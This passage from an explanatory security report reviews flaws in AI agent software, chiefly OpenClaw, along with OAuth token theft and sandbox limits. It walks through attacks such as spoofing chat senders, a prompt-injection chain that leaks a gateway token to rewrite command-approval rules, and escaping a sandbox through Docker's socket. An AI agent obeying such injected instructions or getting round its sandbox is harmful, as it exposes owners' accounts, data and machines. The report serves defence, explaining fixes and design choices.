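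The adapter for Nextcloud Talk, a chat program that organisations can host themselves, had a simple version of the flaw. Nextcloud gives each account a permanent ID and a display name that the user can change. The adapter checked the sender's ID against the agent's allowlist and, if the ID did not match, checked the display name. If the agent's owner had allowed the ID "alice", another employee could change their display name to "alice" and give the agent orders, without stealing Alice's password or breaking into Nextcloud.

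The developers fixed the source code in commit 6b4b604 by removing the second comparison, which they had included for convenience. Their automated tests confirmed that matching by name worked but did not check whether a different person could use the same name.

Telegram's adapter had a similar flaw because it accepted usernames, which people can give up and others can later claim. If an owner had allowed a friend's username, its next holder could give orders to the owner's orchestrator. The fix requires Telegram's permanent numeric IDs, and the developers added a repair command that looks up each username on an existing list and replaces it with an ID. If someone else has already claimed a username, Telegram will presumably return the new holder's ID, so owners should check the repaired list themselves.

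Suwansathit and colleagues attribute the repetition to each of the 15 adapters having its own code for checking senders. The developers of several adapters independently chose to check the readable name instead of the permanent ID. They argue that one shared function for identifying senders would have prevented all 13 flaws of this type, which seems right, provided every adapter had to use it.

### The Slack and Teams flaws of September 2026

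On September 26, 2026, VulnCheck published CVE records for two more flaws in these adapters. In both, the adapter could correctly identify the people involved but failed to apply the owner's rules.

OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100575* (2026), a security company's copy of the first record, describes a flaw affecting group conversations in Slack. Even if the owner had allowed only one participant to use the agent, the others could trigger it and reach its tools and data. The flaw scores 8.7 under CVSS 4.0.

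The second flaw affected the adapters for Microsoft Teams, Google Chat, Matrix and Feishu (a workplace chat service). Owners can list the channels the agent may read, but according to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100582* (2026), the adapters did not apply this list when a request named a particular channel. A person with limited rights, or an agent manipulated by prompt injection, could therefore retrieve messages from channels the owner had excluded. The score is lower, at 7.1, because the attacker could read data but not change it.

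Version 2026.8.1 of the adapters fixed both flaws. Judging by the version number, the fix probably came out several weeks before the CVE records appeared. The records list the adapters as separate packages, so owners should check the adapters' versions as well as the gateway's.

The platform's own permissions could have limited the damage from the second flaw. An agent reads Teams or Google Chat through a bot account and can retrieve only what that account can access. If the owner keeps the bot out of the finance channel, a missing check in OpenClaw does not expose that channel. This is safer than giving the bot access to every channel and relying on OpenClaw to restrict it.

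On the same day, OffSeq also listed authorization flaws in OpenClaw's adapters for Discord, LINE and voice calls, and a flaw in how the Matrix adapter handled upper- and lower-case letters.

Even a perfect adapter depends on the security of the platform's login. Someone who takes over an allowed person's Slack account has the correct permanent ID, so OpenClaw would accept their messages. Owners can reduce this risk by requiring approval outside the chat for dangerous actions.

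### What an OAuth token allows

An agent also needs access to accounts such as mail, calendars and code repositories. Many services grant it through OAuth, a standard that lets a program use someone's account without knowing their password. The owner signs in on the service's own page and approves a list of permissions. The service then issues an access token, which the program sends with each request. An access token often expires within hours, so many services also issue a refresh token, which the program can exchange for new access tokens over a much longer period.

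Anyone who holds an account token can do whatever the owner approved when connecting the account. A thief can read the owner's mail if the token permits it, and if the token also permits sending, the thief can write to the owner's contacts in the owner's name. The thief normally does not have to pass two-factor authentication, because the owner already did so when approving the connection.

Stolen tokens usually work on any computer, because most services check only whether the token is valid and what it permits. A service may require the program's own secret before it accepts a refresh token, but self-hosted software often stores that secret with the token. Some services tie a token to one device or network address, which makes a stolen token less useful.

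Zheng and colleagues report that exposed control panels leaked OAuth secrets too. Secrets can also leak through ordinary logs. Suwansathit and colleagues describe an adapter that wrote Telegram bot tokens to its detailed logs, where anyone with read access could copy the tokens.

### Why a patch does not cancel a stolen token

The service that issued a token controls whether it still works. Upgrading the orchestrator replaces code on the owner's machine but does not make Google or Slack reject a stolen token. Deleting the token from the orchestration layer does not disable a thief's copy either.

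In August 2025, according to Google's threat intelligence team, attackers used OAuth tokens stolen from Drift, a sales chat tool made by Salesloft, to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of many companies. Drift's customers had connected it to these accounts, where they keep records about their clients. The attackers then searched the data for cloud keys and passwords. They did not need a flaw in Salesforce, so its customers had nothing to patch. On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens. This ended the attackers' access, but customers still had to replace any keys in the copied data.

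Drift was a hosted service, so one theft exposed many customers. A thief who breaks into a self-hosted gateway gets only the tokens stored there. But Salesloft and Salesforce could revoke every customer's tokens centrally, while the owner of a self-hosted gateway has to notice the theft and revoke each token separately.

An owner who creates new tokens before closing the security hole may have those stolen too. It is safer to disconnect the gateway, revoke the old tokens at each service, install the fix or rebuild the machine, and only then reconnect the accounts. Revoking a token does not undo changes the thief made while it worked, such as a rule that forwards mail to another address, so the owner should also look for those.

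Storing fewer tokens would leave fewer to revoke. Databricks, a data company, offers a model gateway that can forward each caller's own Claude login to Anthropic without storing any credential. An intruder who copied the gateway's files would find no Claude logins, but one who controlled the running gateway might still capture logins as they passed through. Because each caller must sign in, the gateway is a poor fit for an agent that works overnight. Such an agent needs its own stored token, preferably one with few permissions that the owner can revoke without disconnecting everything else.

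## What the cases share, and the design choices that decide the attack surface

OpenClaw offers the broadest evidence of how agent software fails because researchers have reported so many flaws in it. Suwansathit and colleagues classified 470 security advisories from January 31 to April 15, 2026, by the component that contained the flaw and the stage of an attack in which it would be useful. For selected flaws, they compared the code before and after the fix to identify the mistaken assumption.

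| Component | What it does | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Authenticates connections and routes requests | 121 | 25.7% |
| Channels | Receive messages from chat platforms | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy | Decides which shell commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch | Passes the model's requests to tools such as the browser | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container boundary | Keeps sandboxed tools away from the host | 39 | 8.3% |
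| Plug-ins and skills | Load add-ons | 28 | 6.0% |
| Model's context | Collects the text that the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
| Others | Host system, model provider, messages between agents | 6 | 1.3% |

The gateway also had the most serious flaws, with 7 critical and 47 high-severity advisories. But advisory counts are a poor measure of the danger to owners. An advisory normally records a mistake in OpenClaw's own code, so a malicious skill on ClawHub doesn't produce one. The maintainers also close reports of prompt injection that doesn't bypass another control. Skills and the model's context therefore rank low by this count, although ClawHub had hundreds of malicious skills in February.

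The study's main finding is that OpenClaw enforces trust separately at each call site, the place in the code where one part of the program calls another. Every chat adapter had its own code for recognising senders, and every route to device approval had to pass on the caller's scopes. Fixing one call site leaves the others unchanged, which helps explain why repairing device pairing took months. The study covers only one program and examines only some of its fixes closely. However, Langflow and Paperclip also relied on separate login checks for individual web addresses, and attackers or researchers found addresses that had no check.

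The study attributes the many command-policy flaws to a different mistake. The policy checked a command's text, but the shell that ran the command could interpret it differently. In one case, the shell joined pieces of text that the policy had checked separately. In another, the owner's approval of BusyBox, a single program that contains many others, could cover whatever someone ran through it. The policy also blocked certain options by their full names, but the tools accepted abbreviations. n8n's expression sandbox and Flowise's blocklist had the same weakness. Suwansathit and colleagues suggest starting approved programs directly, without a shell. This prevents a shell from reinterpreting the text, but users can no longer combine several commands in one line.

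### How moderate flaws combine into a serious one

Suwansathit and colleagues show how several OpenClaw flaws formed a path from the model's output to control of a connected machine:

1. An attacker uses prompt injection to make the agent call a tool with the address of the attacker's server in place of the gateway's.
2. OpenClaw connects to that server and sends the gateway's token as part of logging in.
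3. The attacker logs in to the real gateway with the token and has it relay a change to the machine's rules for approving commands.
4. The machine now accepts the attacker's program as approved, and the agent's next command can run it.

At each step, the code relied on a restriction that did not exist. The code that opened the connection accepted any address because its developers expected callers to supply a safe one. The gateway let anyone who could run commands also change the rules about which commands needed approval. The developers fixed these flaws by accepting only gateway addresses the owner had configured and stopping the gateway from relaying changes to the approval rules.

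Severity scores understate the danger of combined flaws because CVSS normally rates each flaw on its own. Under version 3.1, a flaw that lets an administrator run any command over a network can score 7.2, which is below the critical band because few people have administrator rights. If another flaw gives those rights to a stranger, the combined attack needs no login and scores 9.8. Attackers could combine n8n's flaws in the same way, using Ni8mare to log in and an expression flaw to run commands. An owner who patches only critical flaws may leave every part of such an attack in place.

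The OpenClaw chain was most useful against owners who required approval for commands but had made the gateway reachable from outside. An outsider with a stolen token still has to reach the gateway, which is harder if it listens only on loopback. On a default installation, commands run without approval, so an attacker who controls the agent's tool calls can run one without using the chain.

Whole categories of weakness can also reinforce each other. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) lists instructions hidden in outside content, overly broad permissions, weak isolation and poor control of add-ons. It argues that an agent's limits must hold even when the agent is following malicious instructions.

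### The audit of September 2026

Trail of Bits, a security company, later audited OpenClaw through an OpenAI programme that helps open-source projects find and fix flaws. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a summary of the project's own post, reports 24 confirmed flaws. Of these, 2 were high severity, 16 medium and 6 low, and none was critical. Versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33 contain the fixes.

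The auditors searched with AI tools and then reviewed the results themselves. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) explains that AI models produce so many findings that maintainers struggle to separate real flaws from convincing false alarms.

The flaws had several recurring causes. Permissions did not always carry over when an agent's request passed through several steps. Some things had more than one internal name, so a rule that used one name might not apply when another was used. OpenClaw also sometimes checked one resource or action and then used a different one. Long-running agents needed repeated checks so that they would lose access as soon as the owner revoked it.

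The audit found no critical flaws, which suggests that the project had fixed many of its worst problems by then. But the newer version may have had more than a twentieth as many flaws as the 470 in the earlier study, because that study collected the work of many researchers over two and a half months, while the audit was one company's search.

The audit was also not fully independent. OpenAI organised it, supports OpenClaw and employs Steinberger, the project's creator. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, each engagement begins in consultation with the maintainer. This consultation helps the auditors understand the code better, but may also influence which parts they examine and what they count as a flaw.

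### Keeping the caller's limits through every step

The audit and the earlier study both point to the need for permissions that stay with a request. Suppose a person asks an agent to do something, and the agent passes the request to a tool server. If the person's limits should apply throughout, let A₁ be the set of actions the person may take, A₂ the agent's set and A₃ the tool server's. A request r should succeed only if

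r ∈ A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ A₃

Each step can then narrow what the request may do but never widen it. If the software doesn't know who made a request, it should treat the requester's set of scopes as empty and refuse the request. In CVE-2026-33579, OpenClaw's pairing flaw, the core treated a missing set of scopes as containing every scope.

Suwansathit and colleagues recommend a single policy boundary that examines the whole request before anything runs. kagent shows that a single check also needs the requester's identity. The Kubernetes API server checks all of kagent's requests, but by default it receives no information about who asked for them.

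A rule this strict also prevents useful delegation. For example, a help-desk agent may need to reset passwords for employees who cannot do so themselves. The owner would have to permit that one action explicitly and decide who may request it. A mistake in a central check could also affect every route.

Suwansathit and colleagues also propose labelling every piece of text that enters the model's context with its origin. OpenClaw has started to do this for messages between agents, which it once stored as if a user had typed them. But labels alone are not enough to decide whether to allow a tool call, because the software cannot reliably determine which passage led the model to make it. To be safe, the software would have to restrict sensitive tools whenever untrusted text is in the context. An agent that had just read a supplier's web page would then need approval to send an email, even if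 its owner had asked for the email before the agent opened the page.

### The cases compared

The comparison below describes the versions that were attacked or tested, except where it notes a later change. It starts with the design choices that determine who can make a request and what the software lets them do.

| Program | How outsiders could reach it | Login by default | Where it checked permissions | Whose identity its tools used |
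|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Public panels, chat, or a web page in the owner's browser | Usually, but owners could skip it | At many call sites | The owner's |
| AutoGen Studio | A web page in the agent's browser | No | The login check skipped MCP addresses | The developer's |
| Langflow | Servers that owners put online | No, until 1.13.0 | At each web address | The server's |
| n8n | Public forms | Yes, except on public forms | At many points, including each form | The server's |
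| Paperclip | Servers that owners put online, or a web page | Not in local mode; open registration otherwise | At each route | The server's |
| Mage AI | An internet-facing address from its Kubernetes chart | No, until 0.9.78 | Nowhere before the shell | A service account with control of the cluster |
| kagent | Other programs in the cluster, or an interface opened by the owner | No | At the Kubernetes API server | A service account with control of the cluster |
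| LiteLLM | A malicious package | Not relevant to the package | Not relevant to the package | That of the account running Python |

The remaining choices affect what an attacker can get after that.

| Program | Where code ran | Where secrets were | How it trusted add-ons | Who shared it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | On the host, with an optional sandbox | In local files | Skills had the owner's authority | One person, or a team |
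| AutoGen Studio | On the developer's desktop | Visible in its interface | It ran any command offered as an MCP server | Usually one developer |
| Langflow | On the server | In an encrypted database and environment variables | Components ran with the server's rights | Several users |
| n8n | On the server, partly in task runners | In an encrypted database, with the key on the same disk | Not involved | Several users with roles |
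| Paperclip | On the server or in an agent's sandbox | On the server and with its agents | Imported files could define commands | An owner and other registered users |
| Mage AI | In a container | In the container, as a cluster token | Not involved | Anyone who found the page |
| kagent | In pods across the cluster | In Kubernetes Secrets | Not involved | Several users with the same rights |
| LiteLLM | On any machine with the package | In the environment and local files | Its build system installed an unpinned scanner | Many applications |

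Few of these choices are mistakes in every setting. Running code on the developer's desktop is convenient for a private experiment, and a public form is useful only if strangers can open it. The danger comes from combining such choices. Mage AI's missing login, for example, would have mattered much less if its service account had lacked rights in the cluster.

For each case, one change would have prevented the attack or greatly limited it.

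| Case | What would have helped most | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw device pairing | Refusing approvals that arrive without the caller's scopes | Older callers stop working until developers update them |
| Public OpenClaw panels | A login that also applies to connections that look local | Local programs need a token |
| Web pages that reach local agents | A random token on loopback, with an origin check | Developers have to supply the token safely |
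| Langflow and Flowise | Running code in a process without the server's files and keys | Components need another way to use a key |
| n8n | Keeping workflow code and forms away from the server's own files | A more complicated installation |
| Paperclip | Letting only administrators add agents that run commands | Other users have to wait for approval |
| Mage AI | A login and few cluster rights by default | Some tasks need extra setup |
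| kagent | Applying the caller's permissions to each tool call | Users with few rights get less help |
| ClawHub skills | Reading a skill's instructions before installing it | The owner's time |
| LiteLLM packages | Installing only fixed, known versions | Security fixes may arrive later |
| Chat adapters | One shared check that uses permanent sender IDs | Owners have to look up IDs |

Requiring a login by default is among the easiest of these measures, and it would have kept strangers out of Mage AI and out of Langflow servers that logged every visitor in automatically. It doesn't help when the attacker already has an account, as in the kagent example, or when outsiders need access, as with n8n's forms and Flowise's chatbots.

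Narrow permissions and isolated code take more work, but they limit the damage however the attacker got in. A narrow role for Mage AI would have protected the rest of the cluster from both a stranger and someone with a stolen password. The developers are best placed to make this change because they know which rights each feature needs. An owner who has to work this out by trial and error is likely to leave the broad role in place.

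Separate gateways are the strongest protection when users don't trust each other. If each person had their own gateway, a user who exploited the pairing flaw would gain control only of their own agent. But the company would have more servers to update and tokens to manage, and colleagues could not easily continue each other's work.

### What a sandbox can contain

OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* describes containers that keep the agent's tools away from most of the host's files and programs. By default, an enabled sandbox gives tools a separate set of files and no network access. Commands also don't inherit the host's environment variables, where attackers in the Langflow cases looked for cloud keys. The developers say the sandbox is "not a perfect security boundary" but that it materially limits the damage when a model makes a mistake.

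Owners can sandbox every conversation or run only their main one directly on the host. The second option is a reasonable compromise for someone who uses the agent privately and also lets it answer in group chats. But the main conversation is still exposed to prompt injection, for example when the owner asks the agent to read a malicious web page.

Isolation makes some tasks harder. A skill cannot install the packages it needs without a network connection, so the owner has to prepare a container with those packages or allow network access. OpenClaw can also use OpenShell, the sandbox that NemoClaw relies on. One of OpenShell's modes copies files into the sandbox before each command and back out afterwards, which takes time. Each folder or network connection that the owner opens to make a task work also gives an attacker more to use.

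The sandbox can also have flaws. Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw once passed its container settings to Docker without checking them. A malicious plug-in able to change those settings could give a container access to Docker's control socket, which programs use to start and manage containers. Code in the sandbox could then start a new container with access to the host's files. The fix added 691 lines of code and removed 6, which supports the researchers' view that OpenClaw had depended on Docker's defaults for isolation. Cyera, the company that reported Ni8mare, has also disclosed four flaws involving OpenShell.

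Running the gateway in a container as well creates a further problem, because the gateway needs access to the host's control socket to start a sandbox for its tools. The sandbox limits what a manipulated agent can do, but an intruder who takes over the gateway may be able to reach the host through the socket.

Many of the attacks took place outside any sandbox, or began with the attacker controlling the sandbox's settings. An attacker who used CVE-2026-25253, in which a link leaked the gateway's token, could switch commands from the container to the host. In the yahoofinance case, the owner ran the malicious program. Mage AI's commands ran in a container, but the container held a token for the whole cluster. A sandbox therefore protects best when the agent cannot change the sandbox's settings and the sandbox contains no powerful credentials. Even then, it does not stop an agent that is allowed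 to send email from sending a harmful message.

### One trusted person per agent

OpenClaw's maintainers argue that much of the criticism is based on uses they did not intend, since they designed the software for one trusted person per agent. They advise companies to separate agents and credentials at trust boundaries and to turn on sandboxing.

In a post on the OpenClaw blog, Steinberger uses the project's own records to argue that many reports ignore this design. Between January 10 and April 30, 2026, the project received 1,309 reports. The maintainers published 535 as advisories and closed 746 as invalid; the post does not account for the other 28. Of the 109 reports marked critical, they published 14 and closed 95, a publication rate of 13 percent, compared with 43 percent for all other reports.

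These figures support the complaint that maintainers had to deal with many poor reports. They don't measure how often OpenClaw fails to protect people, because the maintainers use their own trust model to decide which reports are invalid. According to the OpenClaw documentation, they close reports that assume hostile users on a shared gateway. Some of those reports may describe real harm to people who use the software in unsupported ways. The 535 published advisories, nearly five a day, are also a large number for software that holds so many credentials.

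Steinberger makes a similar objection to *Agents of Chaos*, a February study in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. According to the post, the researchers ran the agents with administrator rights, broad command-line access, disabled safeguards and no sandbox, and the paper later acknowledged that the safeguards were off. Experiments under those conditions cannot show how often an ordinary installation would fail. But a new owner would get some of these conditions, because OpenClaw by default has no sandbox and lets the agent run commands without asking.

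The assumption that an agent serves one trusted person fits some cases well. CVE-2026-33579 and the Slack flaw of September 2026 posed little danger to an owner who shared the agent with nobody. Steinberger says most of the project's security work concerns threats from multiple users, which most owners never face.

It does not cover outsiders who reach a private agent through its owner's computer. Oasis Security demonstrated a password-guessing attack that worked against a developer using OpenClaw alone on a laptop. ClawHavoc's malicious skills also targeted individual owners. Other people can influence even a single-user agent through the text they write in web pages, emails and skills.

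The maintainers accept part of this in their own advisories. One in the OSV database describes a way for the agent to change the gateway's settings. Only the owner could use the affected feature, but the maintainers rated the flaw high because OpenClaw's security model does not treat the language model as trusted. Version 2026.4.23 replaced a list of forbidden changes with a short list of permitted ones. Treating the language model as untrusted is a better principle for judging flaws than the number of users, since it also protects an owner whose agent has read a malicious page.

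### Shared sessions in version 2.0

OpenClaw has become more open to team use. An earlier version of its security guidance described a "single-user, personal-assistant model", although it already allowed a company team to share an agent for business. Newer guidance allows a gateway for "a team whose members trust each other" and calls group chats and use by several people "supported deployments". The maintainers still do not promise to protect users of the same gateway from each other.

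Version 2.0, released at the end of August 2026, took this further. Pogorelec reports in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (2026) that it added shared cloud sessions. Authorised colleagues can join or take over work in these sessions, according to *Open Source For You*. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* (2026), a summary of a VentureBeat story, describes OpenClaw's change from a personal tool to a platform for teams and companies. The project's developers used a shared installation to build the release.

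Critics object that the defaults did not change to match. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register, points out that the sandbox is off by default and that the new secrets store does not encrypt its contents on disk.

The objection to the sandbox setting is stronger because, by default, an agent outside a sandbox can search and read every conversation on the gateway, including other users'. A prompt injection in one colleague's work could therefore expose another colleague's messages, even if everyone on the team is trustworthy. A sandboxed agent can normally see only its own session and the sessions it started.

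Encryption would help less than the critics suggest. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, had already criticised OpenClaw for keeping tokens and keys in unencrypted files and recommended the operating system's protected password store, which would protect credentials in a stolen backup, for instance. But n8n and Langflow encrypted their users' saved credentials, and intruders could still decrypt them because the software kept the key where they could get it. Version 2.0 made a more useful change for shared work by letting remote machines run tasks without receiving the model providers' credentials, so an intruder on one of those machines would not find them there.

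The other cases suggest that designing software for teams does not guarantee safety either. n8n's roles did not stop ordinary members from taking over the server, and kagent added logins before it could give users different rights. The developers of these programs could not dismiss the flaws by saying that each installation had only one trusted user.

Responsibility depends on who controls each choice. An owner who ignores clear advice and gives strangers access to an agent with broad permissions is responsible for much of the result. The developers are responsible for broken checks and default settings. When they add a feature for teams, they know that people will use it with whatever defaults it has.

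OpenClaw could resolve part of the dispute by changing its defaults when an owner first shares a gateway. Its built-in security audit already warns when it finds signs that people with different levels of trust are using the same installation. It could then turn on the sandbox and limit each agent to its own conversations, while owners who don't share a gateway would keep the more convenient settings. Some skills would stop working until the team gave them network access, and colleagues would have to choose which conversations to share.
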